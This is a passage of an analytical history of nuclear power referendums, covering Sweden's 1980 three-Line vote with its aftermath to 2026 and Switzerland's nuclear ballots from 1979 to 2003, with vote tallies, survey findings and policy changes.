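At first the parties planned to offer voters two options. One was to abandon the six unfinished or unfuelled reactors and close the six running ones within about a decade. The other was to use all twelve and close them later, at a pace that suited the economy. The Conservatives, Liberals and Social Democrats supported the slower plan.

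According to Lofstedt, the option was split in two because the Social Democrats saw themselves as a workers' party and did not want to share it with the Conservatives, the party of business. Norway's Social Democrats had warned them about this. They had campaigned on the same side as the Conservatives in Norway's 1972 referendum on the European Common Market, and many of their voters went on to vote Conservative in general elections. The Swedish party therefore added clauses that the Conservatives could not accept. The three resulting options were called Lines.

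| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting parties | Conservatives | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Communists, Christian Democrats |
| Reactors allowed | Twelve | Twelve | The six in operation |
| Time of closure | As fast as jobs and welfare allow | As fast as jobs and welfare allow | Within ten years |
| Further demands | None | Public ownership of major plants, energy saving, renewables, no direct electric heating in new permanent homes, local safety committees | Energy saving, renewables, no uranium mining |

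Lines 1 and 2 had the same text on reactors and their closure, and differed only in the additions to Line 2. No option kept nuclear power permanently. The Conservatives did not want to close the reactors, yet the option they backed was also a phase-out.

Swedes were evenly divided on nuclear power in September 1979, and supporters pulled ahead that autumn, according to Holmberg and Hedberg (2013) in *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*, a collection of University of Gothenburg studies. This polling contradicts *The Referendum*, an account by the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, which claims that the Social Democrats created the third option to split the vote because most people by then favoured a fast closure. The claim is also doubtful because two slow options would normally split the vote for slow closure.

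But the campaigners were right to suspect tactics. Holmberg and Hedberg report that both the Social Democrats and the Conservatives saw an advantage in having two options against one, and that the Centre Party and the Communists voted against the arrangement in parliament and lost. Line 2 also let Social Democrats who had doubts about nuclear power vote for a phase-out without deserting their party. Holmberg and Hedberg call this a deliberate double message, for nuclear power in the near future and against it in the long run.

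### Waste, safety and cost

Sweden's conditions law of 1977 already made the start of a new reactor depend on experts. Owners could not load fuel until they had shown how and where the highly radioactive waste could be stored with complete safety. The utilities responded with a plan, called KBS-1, to send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing, have the remaining waste melted into glass, seal the glass in metal canisters and bury them about 500 metres down in bedrock.

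In the spring of 1979 the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, then the safety regulator, found that the utilities' waste plan met the law. Most of the geologists it had consulted disagreed, because they did not think the utilities had shown that the rock at their chosen site was sound over a large enough area. In a 1979 motion, opponents in parliament also argued that the utilities had not met the waste requirement, and noted that the Swiss had just voted for similar conditions in their own atomic law.

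The words "complete safety" made the dispute hard to settle. Nobody can test a repository for the thousands of years it has to last, so the inspectorate had to decide how much evidence was enough.

Folkkampanjen makes a more serious charge, that the government decided before the vote to treat a joint victory for Lines 1 and 2 as proof that KBS-1 met the law. If so, people who voted for jobs or cheap electricity were also in effect judging the quality of the bedrock, which was not on the ballot. Folkkampanjen was a party to the dispute, and CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum written twelve days after the vote, gives a less drastic account. It reports that the vote allowed two finished reactors to start, but that the government still had to resolve safety and waste questions before it could license the others.

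Two official inquiries reported in the autumn of 1979. One, a reactor safety committee that the government had appointed after Three Mile Island, published *Säker kärnkraft?* ("Safe nuclear power?"). It found no fault that would force Sweden to give up its reactors, but it wanted operators to be better trained, every reactor to have regular safety reviews, and owners to prepare for a core melt as well as try to prevent one. The other studied the consequences of closing the reactors by about 1990. It considered this possible, but expected electricity to cost more, the country to burn more coal and oil, and households to be poorer than with twelve reactors.

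The campaign for Line 2 was mostly about the economy. *Därför linje 2* (1980), a campaign leaflet, opens with jobs, wages, dependence on oil and the money already invested in the plants, and warns that Sweden could not afford to destroy so much capital in hard times. In *Anförande i Ronneby*, a speech five weeks before the vote, Palme (1980) conceded that nuclear power had aroused more concern than any other environmental problem, but said that no source of energy was free of risk. The safety committee's concerns were less prominent, though Line 2 itself included a safety study of every reactor.

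The economic argument had a weak point. Sweden got about 70% of its energy from imported oil, but much of that oil fuelled vehicles and boilers, so nuclear power could replace it only if people switched to electricity. The CIA's analysts expected Sweden to have surplus generating capacity in the near term and thought it could tolerate some delays or cuts in the nuclear programme. A fast phase-out would still have been expensive, because Sweden had four finished reactors standing idle that could produce electricity at little extra cost.

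From 1980 onward, Line 3 allowed at most 60 reactor-years of operation (six reactors for ten years), compared with about 300 for twelve reactors over 25 years. At Rasmussen's disputed rate, that would reduce the chance of a core melt from about 1.5% to 0.3%.

### The same ballots, 58% and 97%

Statistics Sweden counted 904,968 votes for Line 1, 1,869,344 for Line 2, 1,846,911 for Line 3 and 157,103 blank ballots. Line 2 beat Line 3 by only 22,433 votes, and no Line had a majority. Anyone claiming a majority had to add Lines together, and the result could be very different depending on which Lines they combined.

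| Reading of the result | Lines added | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Run up to twelve reactors | 1 and 2 | 58.1% |
| Close every reactor eventually | 1, 2 and 3 | 96.7% |
| Save energy and develop renewables | 2 and 3 | 77.8% |
| Close every reactor within ten years | 3 | 38.7% |

Swedes faced two questions: whether to start the six new reactors, and whether to give up nuclear power eventually. A voter could want to start the reactors and close them later, start them and keep nuclear power, leave them idle and close the rest, or leave them idle and keep the rest. The ballot papers offered only the two combinations that ended nuclear power.

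The 58% therefore measures a choice that voters had, unlike the 97%, which only blank ballots could lower. The 97% would have been the same even if every supporter of Line 3 had switched to Line 1.

Surveys give a better idea of what people wanted in the long run. Holmberg and Hedberg report that in 1980, 66% of Swedes wanted to abolish nuclear power eventually and 30% wanted to go on using it. A majority did favor a phase-out, but the ballot had no option for the 30% who wanted to keep nuclear power. If all of them voted for Line 1 or Line 2, they made up about half of the 58% who chose those lines.

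Each side cited the vote total that suited it. The American magazine Time reported a clear majority for the "pronukes", and the CIA memorandum described the result as acceptance of an expansion "by a wide margin". In Vienna, Kreisky called the result impressive. But Abrahamson and Johansson (1980) complained in *Summary of the Swedish nuclear power referendum* that American sources had misreported it. They wrote that Sweden would build no more plants and that within about 25 years none would be running. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* came closest to the truth by accepting both readings. Abrahamson and Johansson's reading has lasted longer. In June 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Swedish gov't to take direct stake in new nuclear reactors* still described the 1980 referendum as a vote to phase out nuclear power.

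Fälldin, who was prime minister again, went on television wearing his "No, thank you" button. He said he still opposed nuclear power but would carry out the people's will. Although the vote was only consultative, he did not use its ambiguity to stop the reactors.

Support for nuclear power was strong beside the plants, where the yes side won by as much as three to one, according to *Time*. The *Christian Science Monitor* attributed this partly to jobs. But the support did not extend far from the plants. Line 3 won 39.5% in Kalmar County, which has the Oskarshamn plant, and 41.4% in Uppsala County, which has Forsmark, both a little above the national figure, according to Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980*.

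### Following the party

Swedish researchers studied their campaign much more closely than the Austrians had studied theirs. The *Referendum study 1980* team telephoned voters in January and early February, interviewed them again shortly before the vote, and sent them a questionnaire afterwards, so the team could see who changed their minds and in which direction.

About three quarters of voters chose a Line that their own party supported. Of those who changed their view of nuclear power between the September election and the referendum, about four in five moved towards their party's position. Nine in ten supporters of the Centre Party and of the Communists voted for Line 3. Among Social Democrats, 74% voted for Line 2 and 19% for Line 3. Liberal supporters were the least likely to follow their party, with only 45% choosing Line 2 and 28% choosing Line 3.

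This agreement could reflect people joining the party that shared their opinion, as some certainly did, but Holmberg and Hedberg have evidence from earlier years that parties also changed their supporters' opinions. In 1974, supporters of the Social Democrats and the Centre Party held very similar views on nuclear power. After the two parties took opposite positions in the spring of 1975, their supporters' views diverged.

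Polling from before and after the referendum supports the same conclusion. The table gives the percentage in favour of nuclear power minus the percentage against, from Holmberg and Hedberg's election surveys.

| Supporters of | 1979 | 1980 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | +30 | +57 | +30 |
| Liberals | −2 | +24 | −12 |
| Social Democrats | +18 | +28 | +7 |
| Centre Party | −72 | −68 | −65 |
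| Communists | −60 | −58 | −58 |
| All voters | −5 | +9 | −6 |

In 1980 support for nuclear power rose sharply among supporters of the three parties that campaigned for Lines 1 and 2, but hardly rose among supporters of the other parties. Two years later the gain had vanished. Fading memories of Three Mile Island could explain a rise, but not why it happened mainly in three parties or why it reversed. Most of those who turned against nuclear power after the vote were Social Democrats who had opposed it in 1979 and then voted for Line 2.

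The parties may have influenced the result less than this suggests. Opinion moved about 15 points in their favour, but Lines 1 and 2 finished 19 points ahead of Line 3, so on this crude comparison they would have narrowly won without the shift. Some of the 1980 rise in support could also be an effect of the vote, since voting for a side can lead people to describe themselves as its supporters.

A voter who cannot judge a risk assessment may sensibly rely on politicians whose values she shares. Around nine in ten voters knew which Line the largest parties supported. But the parties chose their Lines partly to distinguish themselves from each other, so a voter who took Line 2 as her party's considered opinion of reactor risk was also following its electoral tactics.

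### Starting the reactors and adding filters

Forsmark 1 was connected to the grid on 6 June 1980, eleven weeks after the vote, and Ringhals 3 followed in September. The last two of the twelve reactors, Oskarshamn 3 and Forsmark 3, began supplying power in March 1985. These dates come from *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body.

Meanwhile, the safety committee's advice to prepare for a core melt led Sweden's nuclear plants to add filtered vents. A melting core produces steam and gas, and the pressure can eventually burst the containment building. Operators can prevent this by letting gas out, but the gas carries radioactive material, so a filtered vent passes it through a filter first. The government required a filter at Barsebäck, where the owner built a concrete silo holding 10,000 cubic metres of gravel and put it into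 service in 1985. The other plants had to have filters by the end of 1988, and most used water instead of gravel.

Engineers designed the system to work for the first 24 hours without operator action. Its main purpose was to stop caesium, which can contaminate land for decades. For a reactor the size of Barsebäck's, no more than about 0.1% of the caesium in the core was to escape. *Stråldoser och markbeläggning i Sverige efter en stor kärnkraftolycka* (1995), a report from the radiation safety authority, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, describes the possible effects of a large release. In one case, several hundred square kilometres would be unusable for decades. People under the plume up to 100 or 150 km away might need to leave quickly, but the warning would come too late.

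A filter can greatly reduce the harm from a core melt, though it does not make one less likely. Sweden's twelve reactors after 1988 were therefore safer in an important respect than the ones Swedes had voted on. Voters who chose Line 1 or Line 2 gave permission to run the plants, and the government went on deciding how much danger was tolerable.

### The year 2010

Parliament passed an energy act in June 1980 and set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor, a date that was on none of the ballot papers. Planners expected a reactor to last about 25 years, so the newest ones, due to start in 1985, would be worn out in 2010. Utilities also wrote off the cost of a reactor over 25 years, so in theory, Lofstedt points out, the phase-out would not destroy any capital.

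Sweden could meet the phase-out date only if it learned to do without the reactors' electricity, but it came to rely on it more. The surplus from the new reactors made electricity cheap. Utilities promoted electric heating to find customers for the output of the last two reactors, and in January 1984 the government cut the electricity tax. Residential electricity use grew by about 5% a year in the 1980s, although the energy act was supposed to discourage electric heating. Folkkampanjen complains, with some justification, that Lines 2 and 3 together had won a mandate to limit electric heating. By 1987 the reactors generated nearly half of the country's electricity.

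After Chernobyl, 75% of Swedes wanted to abolish nuclear power in the long run and 12% wanted to keep it, according to the surveys that Holmberg and Hedberg use. In 1988 parliament ordered the first two reactors to close, one at Barsebäck in 1995 and one at Ringhals in 1996. Birgitta Dahl, the Social Democratic minister for energy and the environment, called the decision "irrevocable". In August 1989 two leaders of the trade union confederation, Stig Malm and Rune Molin, warned that an early phase-out would at least double electricity prices and lead to job losses. Five months later Molin took over Dahl's energy portfolio. The Social Democrats, Liberals and Centre Party dropped the two closing dates in 1991, and in 1997 parliament also dropped the 2010 deadline for the full phase-out.

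None of this violated the wording of Lines 1 and 2, which tied the pace of closure to jobs and welfare, so a government could always say it was still too early to close the reactors. Line 3 set a deadline, and voters could have checked whether the government met it.

### Closing Barsebäck

The 1997 decision singled out Barsebäck, a plant close to Malmö and Copenhagen. CIA analysts had predicted in 1980 that opponents would target it first because so many people lived nearby. Its first reactor closed on 30 November 1999 and its second in 2005.

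By then most Swedes did not want the closures. In 1998, 57% still favoured abolishing nuclear power in the long run, but only 29% wanted to begin in the years the government had chosen, and 52% wanted to begin later or never. In 2004, 60% thought closing the second reactor was a bad idea. Even most supporters of the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, which had agreed on the closure, opposed it. By 2005, the share who wanted an eventual phase-out had fallen to 33%.

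Holmberg had suggested years earlier, before any reactor closed, that it is easier to support a phase-out while it is distant and abstract than when somebody has to switch off a working plant and pay for the replacement. The surveys fit that explanation but don't exclude others, such as growing concern about climate change. They also make it hard to say what obeying the referendum would have meant in 2005, when most voters opposed the phase-out under way, although voters in 1980 had asked for one.

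Holmberg and Hedberg also found that from 1985 onward members of parliament were on average more critical of nuclear power than the public, and became less critical as the public did. The parties had led public opinion on nuclear power in the 1970s but were following it by the 2000s.

### Repeal

Four centre-right parties won the 2006 election after agreeing to close no reactors during the next term. In 2010, the year once set for closing the last reactor, parliament abolished the phase-out and allowed up to ten new reactors on existing sites to replace the old ones. The Social Democrats, Greens and Left Party voted against. An ordinary parliamentary majority thus reversed the result of a consultative referendum without holding a new one, whereas Austria's large parties had said that only voters could undo the 1978 vote.

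The repeal had public support, though not for everything it allowed. In 2008, 51% of Swedes wanted to use nuclear power in the long run and 31% wanted to abolish it, but only 21% wanted more than the existing ten reactors. Replacing worn-out reactors was reasonably consistent with that opinion, but it conflicted with the text of Lines 1 and 2, under which Sweden was to build no more plants.

Four more reactors closed between 2016 and 2020, two at Oskarshamn and two at Ringhals. The World Nuclear Association blames the phase-out policy at one point, but its detailed account puts more weight on low electricity prices, a special tax on nuclear capacity and the cost of new safety equipment. The owners made the decisions, but politics still played some part. Parliament had set the tax, and *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017) dates a new period of restraint on nuclear power from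 the Social Democrats' and Greens' return to government in 2014. Six of the twelve reactors remain and supply about 30% of Sweden's electricity.

### Building again

Support for nuclear power fell after the Fukushima accident and rose again after the Christian Democrats campaigned for it in the 2018 election. The share of Swedes who wanted to use nuclear power in the long run increased from 26% in 2017 to 40% in 2021, so parties could evidently still move opinion. A right-wing coalition under Ulf Kristersson took office in 2022, and in November 2023 parliament removed the limit of ten reactors and the rule that confined them to existing sites.

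Private companies were reluctant to build without help, so in 2025 parliament approved state loans for up to about 5,000 megawatts of new capacity, roughly four large reactors. In June 2026 the government decided that the state would become part-owner of Videberg Kraft, a company set up to build reactors at Ringhals, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026), a government press release. The state is to hold 60%. The company has chosen three small 470-megawatt reactors from Rolls-Royce SMR. The European Commission still has to approve the aid, which the government expects it to do in late 2027, and the first reactors could be ready in the mid-2030s, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026), a Finnish news report.

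Other companies want to build in places that have never had a reactor. Regeringskansliet's *Ännu en ansökan om etablering av ny kärnkraft* (2026) reports that Blykalla, a Swedish developer of small reactors, applied in August 2026 to build at Untra, north of Uppsala. None of these projects has reached construction.

The state is also taking on more responsibility for waste. The 1977 law barred owners from starting a reactor until they showed they could store its waste. In May 2026 the government proposed to share the fixed costs of a waste system for new reactors, estimated at 122 billion kronor, with up to 61 billion more if costs rise. The state's liability could last from 2035 to 2159, according to POWER's trade report *Blykalla, Studsvik File for Up to 1.7 GW of New Swedish Nuclear*.

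Investors also remember the phase-out. In June 2026, a government inquiry proposed giving owners a right to compensation if a political decision stops a reactor before it enters operation. Austria's utilities sued for this kind of compensation after the Zwentendorf referendum and lost. Under the proposal, a future parliament or electorate could still change its mind, but doing so would be more expensive.

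Voters have had a direct say only locally. The company Kärnfull Next was studying sites in Karlshamn, a municipality in the southern county of Blekinge, when residents voted 60.9% against in a consultative referendum in June 2026. The company then gave up the project. In 1980 only 28.9% of Blekinge's voters had chosen Line 3, ten points below the national figure. The two votes do not show that anyone changed sides, because they are 46 years apart and cover different areas, and because a person can support nuclear power for Sweden but oppose a reactor nearby.

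The Social Democrats won the most votes in the general election of September 2026 but could not form a government. The Centre Party had promised during the campaign to support them, but on 29 November it joined Kristersson's Moderates (the Conservatives of 1980), the Christian Democrats and the Liberals. Under their agreement, the planned expansion of nuclear power "will continue" (Cunnane, 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). Two of the four parties had campaigned for Line 3 in 1980.

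## Switzerland votes repeatedly, 1979 to 2003

Swiss voters decided eight separate nuclear proposals between 1979 and 2003, each with a yes or a no. It is therefore easier to tell what they accepted and refused than it is in Sweden, which put its whole nuclear policy on one ballot and then argued for decades about what the result meant. Two reactor accidents and the end of a disputed project also fell between the Swiss votes, so the results may also show how such events affect voters.

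By 1971 Switzerland had three reactors, two at Beznau in the canton of Aargau and one at Mühleberg near Bern. They had met little resistance, but opposition grew to the plants planned next, especially the one at Kaiseraugst.

### The occupation of Kaiseraugst

Kaiseraugst, a village on the Rhine in the canton of Aargau, is only about 10 km from the city of Basel, so many of the people closest to the planned reactor lived in other cantons. On 1 April 1975 a group committed to non-violence occupied the site, where preparatory earthworks had just begun. About 15,000 people came to a rally there a few days later. The occupiers left after about eleven weeks, once the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, had agreed to talks, and work on the site never resumed.

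The occupiers had stopped a project on which their region had no binding vote, because the federal government licensed nuclear plants. A cross-party committee wanted to change that, and in May 1976 it filed a popular initiative with more than 120,000 signatures. *Volksinitiative zur Wahrung der Volksrechte und der Sicherheit beim Bau und Betrieb* (Hirter 2024) describes the aim as making energy decisions more democratic.

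### A local vote as part of the licence

The initiative's full text is in the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative zur Wahrung der Volksrechte und der Sicherheit* (1978), the decision by which the federal parliament sent it to the voters. The initiative would have required a concession from parliament, valid for at most 25 years, for every nuclear plant, nuclear fuel processing plant and radioactive waste store, and for every extension of an existing facility.

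Parliament could have granted the concession only if two sets of voters agreed. The host municipality and the municipalities bordering it would have voted as one electorate. Each canton with any territory within 30 km of the plant would have voted separately, and a no in any of them would have ended the project. At least six months before the first of these votes, the authorities would have had to publish their plans for protecting the population in a disaster.

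Even with the region's approval, Parliament could have granted the concession only if the protection of people and the environment was guaranteed, and it would have had to close a plant, without compensation, if safety later required it. Local voters could therefore have blocked a dangerous plant but could not have authorized one.

The five plants running or under construction on 1 June 1975 would have needed a concession but no vote. Renewing the concession after 25 years would have required a new procedure, so even these plants would probably have needed a vote eventually. At Kaiseraugst, which protesters were occupying on that date, only preparatory work had begun, so the plant would probably have needed a vote at once.

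According to Menzi (2010), in *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke*, the Federal Council objected that regional votes would bind the federal authorities when they carried out a federal law, which it considered contrary to the Swiss constitutional system. The initiative would have amended the constitution, so the objection was about consistency with the existing rules, and voters were free to make an exception. But there was also a practical problem behind the objection, because a single canton could refuse a plant whose electricity the whole country would use. It could also refuse a waste store, although the waste already existed and had to go somewhere.

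The government also objected to the wording. The initiative required the consent of those entitled to vote, which the Federal Council took to mean a majority of the whole electorate, not just of those who voted. Not voting would then have had the same effect as voting no. At a turnout of 70%, a plant would have needed 71% of the votes. At 50%, roughly the turnout in the vote on the initiative itself, a plant would have been rejected even if everyone who voted had said yes.

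Supporters of nuclear power feared that the initiative would amount to a ban on new plants. The results suggest that it would have blocked Kaiseraugst, because of opposition in the surrounding region rather than in host municipalities generally. Voters in Döttingen, where Beznau stands, and in Mühleberg, Däniken and Leibstadt clearly rejected the initiative, although it would have given places like theirs a veto. Aargau, the canton with the most reactors, gave it only 35.4%. But 69% of voters in the canton of Basel-Stadt supported it, as did clear majorities around Kaiseraugst. Under the 30 km rule, Basel-Stadt alone could have stopped the plant.

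The initiative would have given no vote to neighbours abroad, such as the Germans across the Rhine from Kaiseraugst or the Austrians in Vorarlberg who demonstrated against the Swiss project at Rüthi. It only obliged the Swiss government to work to protect people on both sides of the border.

### Voting no to say no to nuclear power

The campaign was one of the fiercest and most expensive of the 1970s. Publicly owned electricity companies spent heavily against the initiative, and critics questioned the use of public money to influence a vote. The Social Democrats supported the initiative, but Willi Ritschard, their minister responsible for energy, campaigned against it. On 18 February 1979, voters rejected it by 51.2% to 48.8%, with a turnout of about 50%.

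After each federal vote, the research institute GfS and university political scientists interviewed a sample of citizens for a series called VOX. GfS's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 18. Februar 1979* reports that the main motive for voting yes was fear of nuclear power, cited by 45% of yes voters. Only 11% said that the people affected should decide, although this was the initiative's central point. Among no voters, 40% said that the country needed the energy, and 6% said it was undemocratic for a minority to decide. Only one of the 264 no voters in the sample mentioned the disputed wording about the electorate.

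The institute also found that 15% of no voters had meant to vote against nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear plants had to vote yes on this ballot, but these people had apparently read the question as "nuclear power, yes or no?" and answered no. Another 4% made the opposite mistake, voting yes to support nuclear power. GfS counted someone as mistaken only if their answers to a second set of questions also contradicted their vote. Mistakes were most common among voters with only primary schooling, at 35%, and the institute found none among university graduates.

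If these percentages held for the whole country, about 145,000 no votes should have been yes votes, and about 37,000 yes votes should have been no votes. Correcting both gives

920,480 + 145,000 − 37,000 ≈ 1,028,000 yes votes, or 54.5%.

The initiative would then have won the popular vote. It also needed a majority of the cantons, which an increase of about 3.5 points in every canton would have given it. The national correction was larger, at 5.7 points, so the initiative may well have failed because some of its natural supporters misunderstood the ballot. However, the 15% represents only about 40 people in the sample, and the survey was too small to show how the mistakes were distributed across the cantons.

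Voters on both sides knew little about energy. About a third could roughly estimate how much of Switzerland's energy came from oil, and even fewer knew how much of it motor vehicles used. But people can vote as they intend without knowing these figures, and those who know them can still vote for the wrong side by mistake. The 15% is therefore more worrying for anyone trying to infer what the public wants from the result.

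### The act that voters misunderstood

While the initiative was pending, the government prepared a revision of the Atomic Energy Act as an alternative. In its proposal to parliament, the Federal Council promised the public more say in licensing and proposed requiring proof that a new plant was needed (Bundesrat, 1977). The revised act also required long-term safe storage of the waste and let anyone file an objection to a project, but it left the decision with the federal authorities.

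This offer had already helped to defeat the initiative. In the February survey, 43% of no voters fully agreed that people could safely reject the initiative because the revised act met its main demands. Opponents of nuclear power then forced an optional referendum on the act. On 20 May 1979, 68.9% voted to accept it, on a turnout of 37%. Because turnout had fallen since February, only about 17,000 more people voted for the act than had voted against the initiative.

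GfS (formally the Schweizerische Gesellschaft für praktische Sozialforschung) asked people which of four provisions were in the act. One provision, that new plants and waste stores would need the voters' consent, was not in the act, but 58% of yes voters and 59% of no voters believed it was. Supporters of the act had advertised that voters, municipalities and cantons could have a say, which was true only in the sense that they could object. Almost half of yes voters also wrongly believed that plant owners would have unlimited liability for accidents.

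In February voters had narrowly refused to make local consent a condition of the licence. Three months later, most of those who accepted the new act thought it introduced something similar. Of the act's supporters, 54% fully agreed that voters should decide for themselves whether to live with nuclear plants, so the two results do not show that the Swiss were content to leave the decision to experts and parliament.

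The Three Mile Island accident happened between the two votes. The share of respondents who fully agreed that nuclear plants were no more dangerous than other sources of energy fell from 16% to 11%. Only 10% fully accepted that such an accident could not happen in Switzerland. The act still passed, and the accident may even have helped it, because 41% of its supporters said they wanted better control or greater safety. An accident's effect is hard to infer from a referendum result when both sides can claim to be the cautious one.

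### No further plants? The vote of 1984

The next, simpler initiative would have banned any new plant after Leibstadt, which was almost finished, and any replacement for the existing ones, so nuclear power would have ended when the reactors wore out. A second initiative on the same ballot would have promoted energy saving and alternative energy sources, partly through a new energy tax. On 23 September 1984, 45.0% voted for the first and 45.8% for the second, with a turnout of 41.7%.

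The government had granted the proposed Kaiseraugst plant a framework licence in 1981, but parliament had not finished dealing with it. In the debate recorded in *Zukunft ohne weitere Atomkraftwerke* (1984), the federal president, Leon Schlumpf, conceded that the vote was implicitly a plebiscite on the plant, though he thought it was about much more. The ban on new plants received 74.4% of the vote in Basel-Stadt and 31.4% in Aargau.

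Voters understood this question better than the one in 1979. According to GfS's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1984* (1984), 73% of those who voted mentioned first that the initiative would ban new plants. Another 12% wrongly thought that existing plants would have to close. Education, which had clearly affected how people voted in 1979, now had almost no effect, and party had more. Three quarters of Social Democratic supporters voted for the initiative, while support among followers of the centre-right parties had fallen by about ten points since 1979. Voters without a party, about a third of the total, narrowly rejected it.

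The 1984 result is a better guide to opinion than the 1979 result because the question was clearer. As the last nuclear vote before Chernobyl, it is also the natural baseline for measuring the accident's effect.

### A halt but no phase-out, 1990

In March 1985 parliament gave final approval to the framework licence for Kaiseraugst. The government, parliament and, on one reading of the 1984 vote, the national majority supported the project. But the region still refused to accept it, and after Chernobyl few politicians believed it could be built. In March 1988 politicians from the centre-right parties, which had long defended the plant, asked the government to give it up. Parliament agreed. The state paid the owners 350 million francs in compensation, though they had spent well over a billion.

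No referendum had rejected Kaiseraugst. Basel's voters never received the veto that the 1979 initiative would have given them, but their persistent opposition had much the same effect thirteen years after the occupation. A vote at the start might have stopped the project before its owners had spent so much money on it.

Swissvotes traces two new initiatives to the Chernobyl accident. With one, the Social Democrats wanted to close the existing plants "as soon as possible" and build no more. The other was only for a ten-year moratorium on licensing new plants. The government opposed both, calling the replacement of nuclear power an illusion and warning of intolerable damage to the economy. Supporters of the moratorium called it a pause for thought, while an article in the opponents' press material called moratoriums a dangerous pause from thinking. The opponents' committee, the Schweizerisches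 Aktionskomitee gegen die beiden Atom-Initiativen, pointed out in its final appeal, *Nein zu Ausstieg und Moratorium* (1990), that nuclear plants supplied 40% of Switzerland's electricity.

On 23 September 1990, voters rejected the phase-out, with 47.1% in favour, but approved the moratorium by 946,077 votes to 789,209 (54.5%), according to the official count in Bundesrat (1991). Turnout was about 39%. *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* (Menzi, 2010) describes the result as a pause for thought instead of an immediate exit. The moratorium was only the tenth popular initiative to succeed in a hundred years.

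About 130,000 more people voted for the moratorium than for the phase-out, a difference of 7% to 8% of those voting. This group decided both results and, unlike Swedish voters in 1980, could accept the moratorium while rejecting the phase-out.

However, some voters may have thought that the phase-out would be faster than the committee behind the initiative intended. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (Buri and Schloeth, 1991) reports that 37% of the people who could describe the initiative mentioned an immediate exit. The text set no date, and the committee had spoken of a gradual exit by 2030. About two thirds of voters had decided several weeks before the vote, and almost half said that their position had always been clear. Buri and Schloeth concluded that nuclear power had become a matter of faith for many people, which made rational discussion difficult. But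 voters who had heard the same arguments for fifteen years may also have had good reasons for their settled views.

### How much did Chernobyl change?

The 1984 initiative, which won 45.0% of the vote, would have banned new plants permanently, while the 1990 moratorium, which won 54.5%, lasted only ten years. Some people who had rejected the permanent ban could support a temporary one without having changed their minds, so the 9.5-point rise may not all be due to Chernobyl.

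The 1990 phase-out proposal helps narrow the range because it went further than the 1984 ban. Anyone who wanted to close the existing plants early would presumably also have accepted a ban on new ones. If the Swiss had voted on the 1984 proposal again in 1990, support should therefore have been between that for the phase-out (47.1%) and that for the moratorium (54.5%), an increase of 2 to 9.5 points since 1984. Chernobyl may not account for all of this increase, and slightly different people voted in the two years, but opposition to new plants very probably grew.

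The cantons did not all move in the same direction. The table shows the percentage of yes votes in each ballot. The figures come from GfS's 1984 survey report and from Buri and Schloeth, except for the national figure for the moratorium, which is the official result.

| | Ban on new plants, 1984 | Phase-out, 1990 | Ten-year moratorium, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 45.0 | 47.1 | 54.5 |
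| Basel-Stadt | 74.4 | 63.4 | 71.0 |
| Basel-Landschaft | 65.8 | 53.6 | 63.7 |
| Aargau | 31.4 | 32.3 | 39.2 |
| Zurich | 41.6 | 45.0 | 52.7 |
| Bern | 42.5 | 48.4 | 56.8 |
| Geneva | 56.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

In the two Basel cantons, the moratorium won less support in 1990 than the permanent ban had in 1984, even though it was a milder measure. Chernobyl had happened between the two votes, but parliament had also given up the nearby Kaiseraugst reactor project. Turnout fell more in the two Basels than in the country as a whole. The most likely explanation is that many people there had been voting against that particular reactor and had less reason to vote once it was gone. For them, the end of the project mattered more than Chernobyl. The national figure includes the Basel cantons, so support rose somewhat more in the rest of the country than that figure suggests.

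### What the safety authority was finding

The federal safety authority, called the Hauptabteilung für die Sicherheit der Kernanlagen (HSK) from 1982, reviewed the plants throughout these years and let them all keep running, but demanded expensive improvements. The older plants, Beznau and Mühleberg, had to add protected emergency systems that could cool the reactor if an earthquake, flood or attack disabled the normal ones. After Chernobyl the authority required filtered vents like those in Sweden, and the Swiss plants had installed them by the early 1990s. It also required the owners to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment of each plant.

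In 1990, the year of the moratorium vote, inspectors at Mühleberg found cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel that guides the cooling water. The nuclear safety authority, HSK, let the reactor run while the owner monitored the cracks, and in 1996 the owner fitted steel rods to hold the shroud together. Opponents cited the cracks for years as a reason to close the plant. HSK held that a reactor with a known and monitored fault could still meet the legal requirements.

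These findings seem to have played a small part in the voters' decisions. In the two 1979 surveys, none of the leading motives voters gave involved a finding by the safety authority. Even among those who rejected the February initiative, only 26% fully agreed that nuclear plants were safe and no more dangerous than other energy sources, and half fully agreed that nobody should start building new plants until the waste problem was solved. Most of them voted no without being convinced by the official assurance that the plants were safe enough, because they judged an energy shortage to be worse than the danger.

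The authority was also poorly placed to act as a neutral adviser. It belonged to the Federal Office of Energy, and the minister who headed that office's department argued the government's case against the initiatives. This does not mean the authority's engineers distorted their findings, but voters who suspected this had no easy way to check. Switzerland made the authority fully independent only in 2009.

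### Both proposals fail, 2003

The moratorium expired in 2000. It had covered only new plants, so the government had allowed owners to raise the output of existing reactors while it lasted. Opponents had by then filed two more initiatives. *MoratoriumPlus* would have stopped new plants for another ten years and banned output increases at existing ones. Running a reactor for more than 40 years would have required an extension from parliament. Each extension could have lasted at most ten years and would have been open to an optional referendum. Like the 1979 initiative, this would have made plant licensing subject to a popular vote, but the whole country would have voted instead of the region.

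The second initiative, *Strom ohne Atom* ("Electricity without nuclear power"), would have closed Beznau and Mühleberg within two years, and Gösgen and Leibstadt after 30 years of operation. As in the 1970s, the government advised voters to reject both initiatives and offered a new law instead. Bundesrat (2001) explained that the planned Nuclear Energy Act met several of their demands, including a right of appeal to an independent court. Parliament passed the act two months before the vote.

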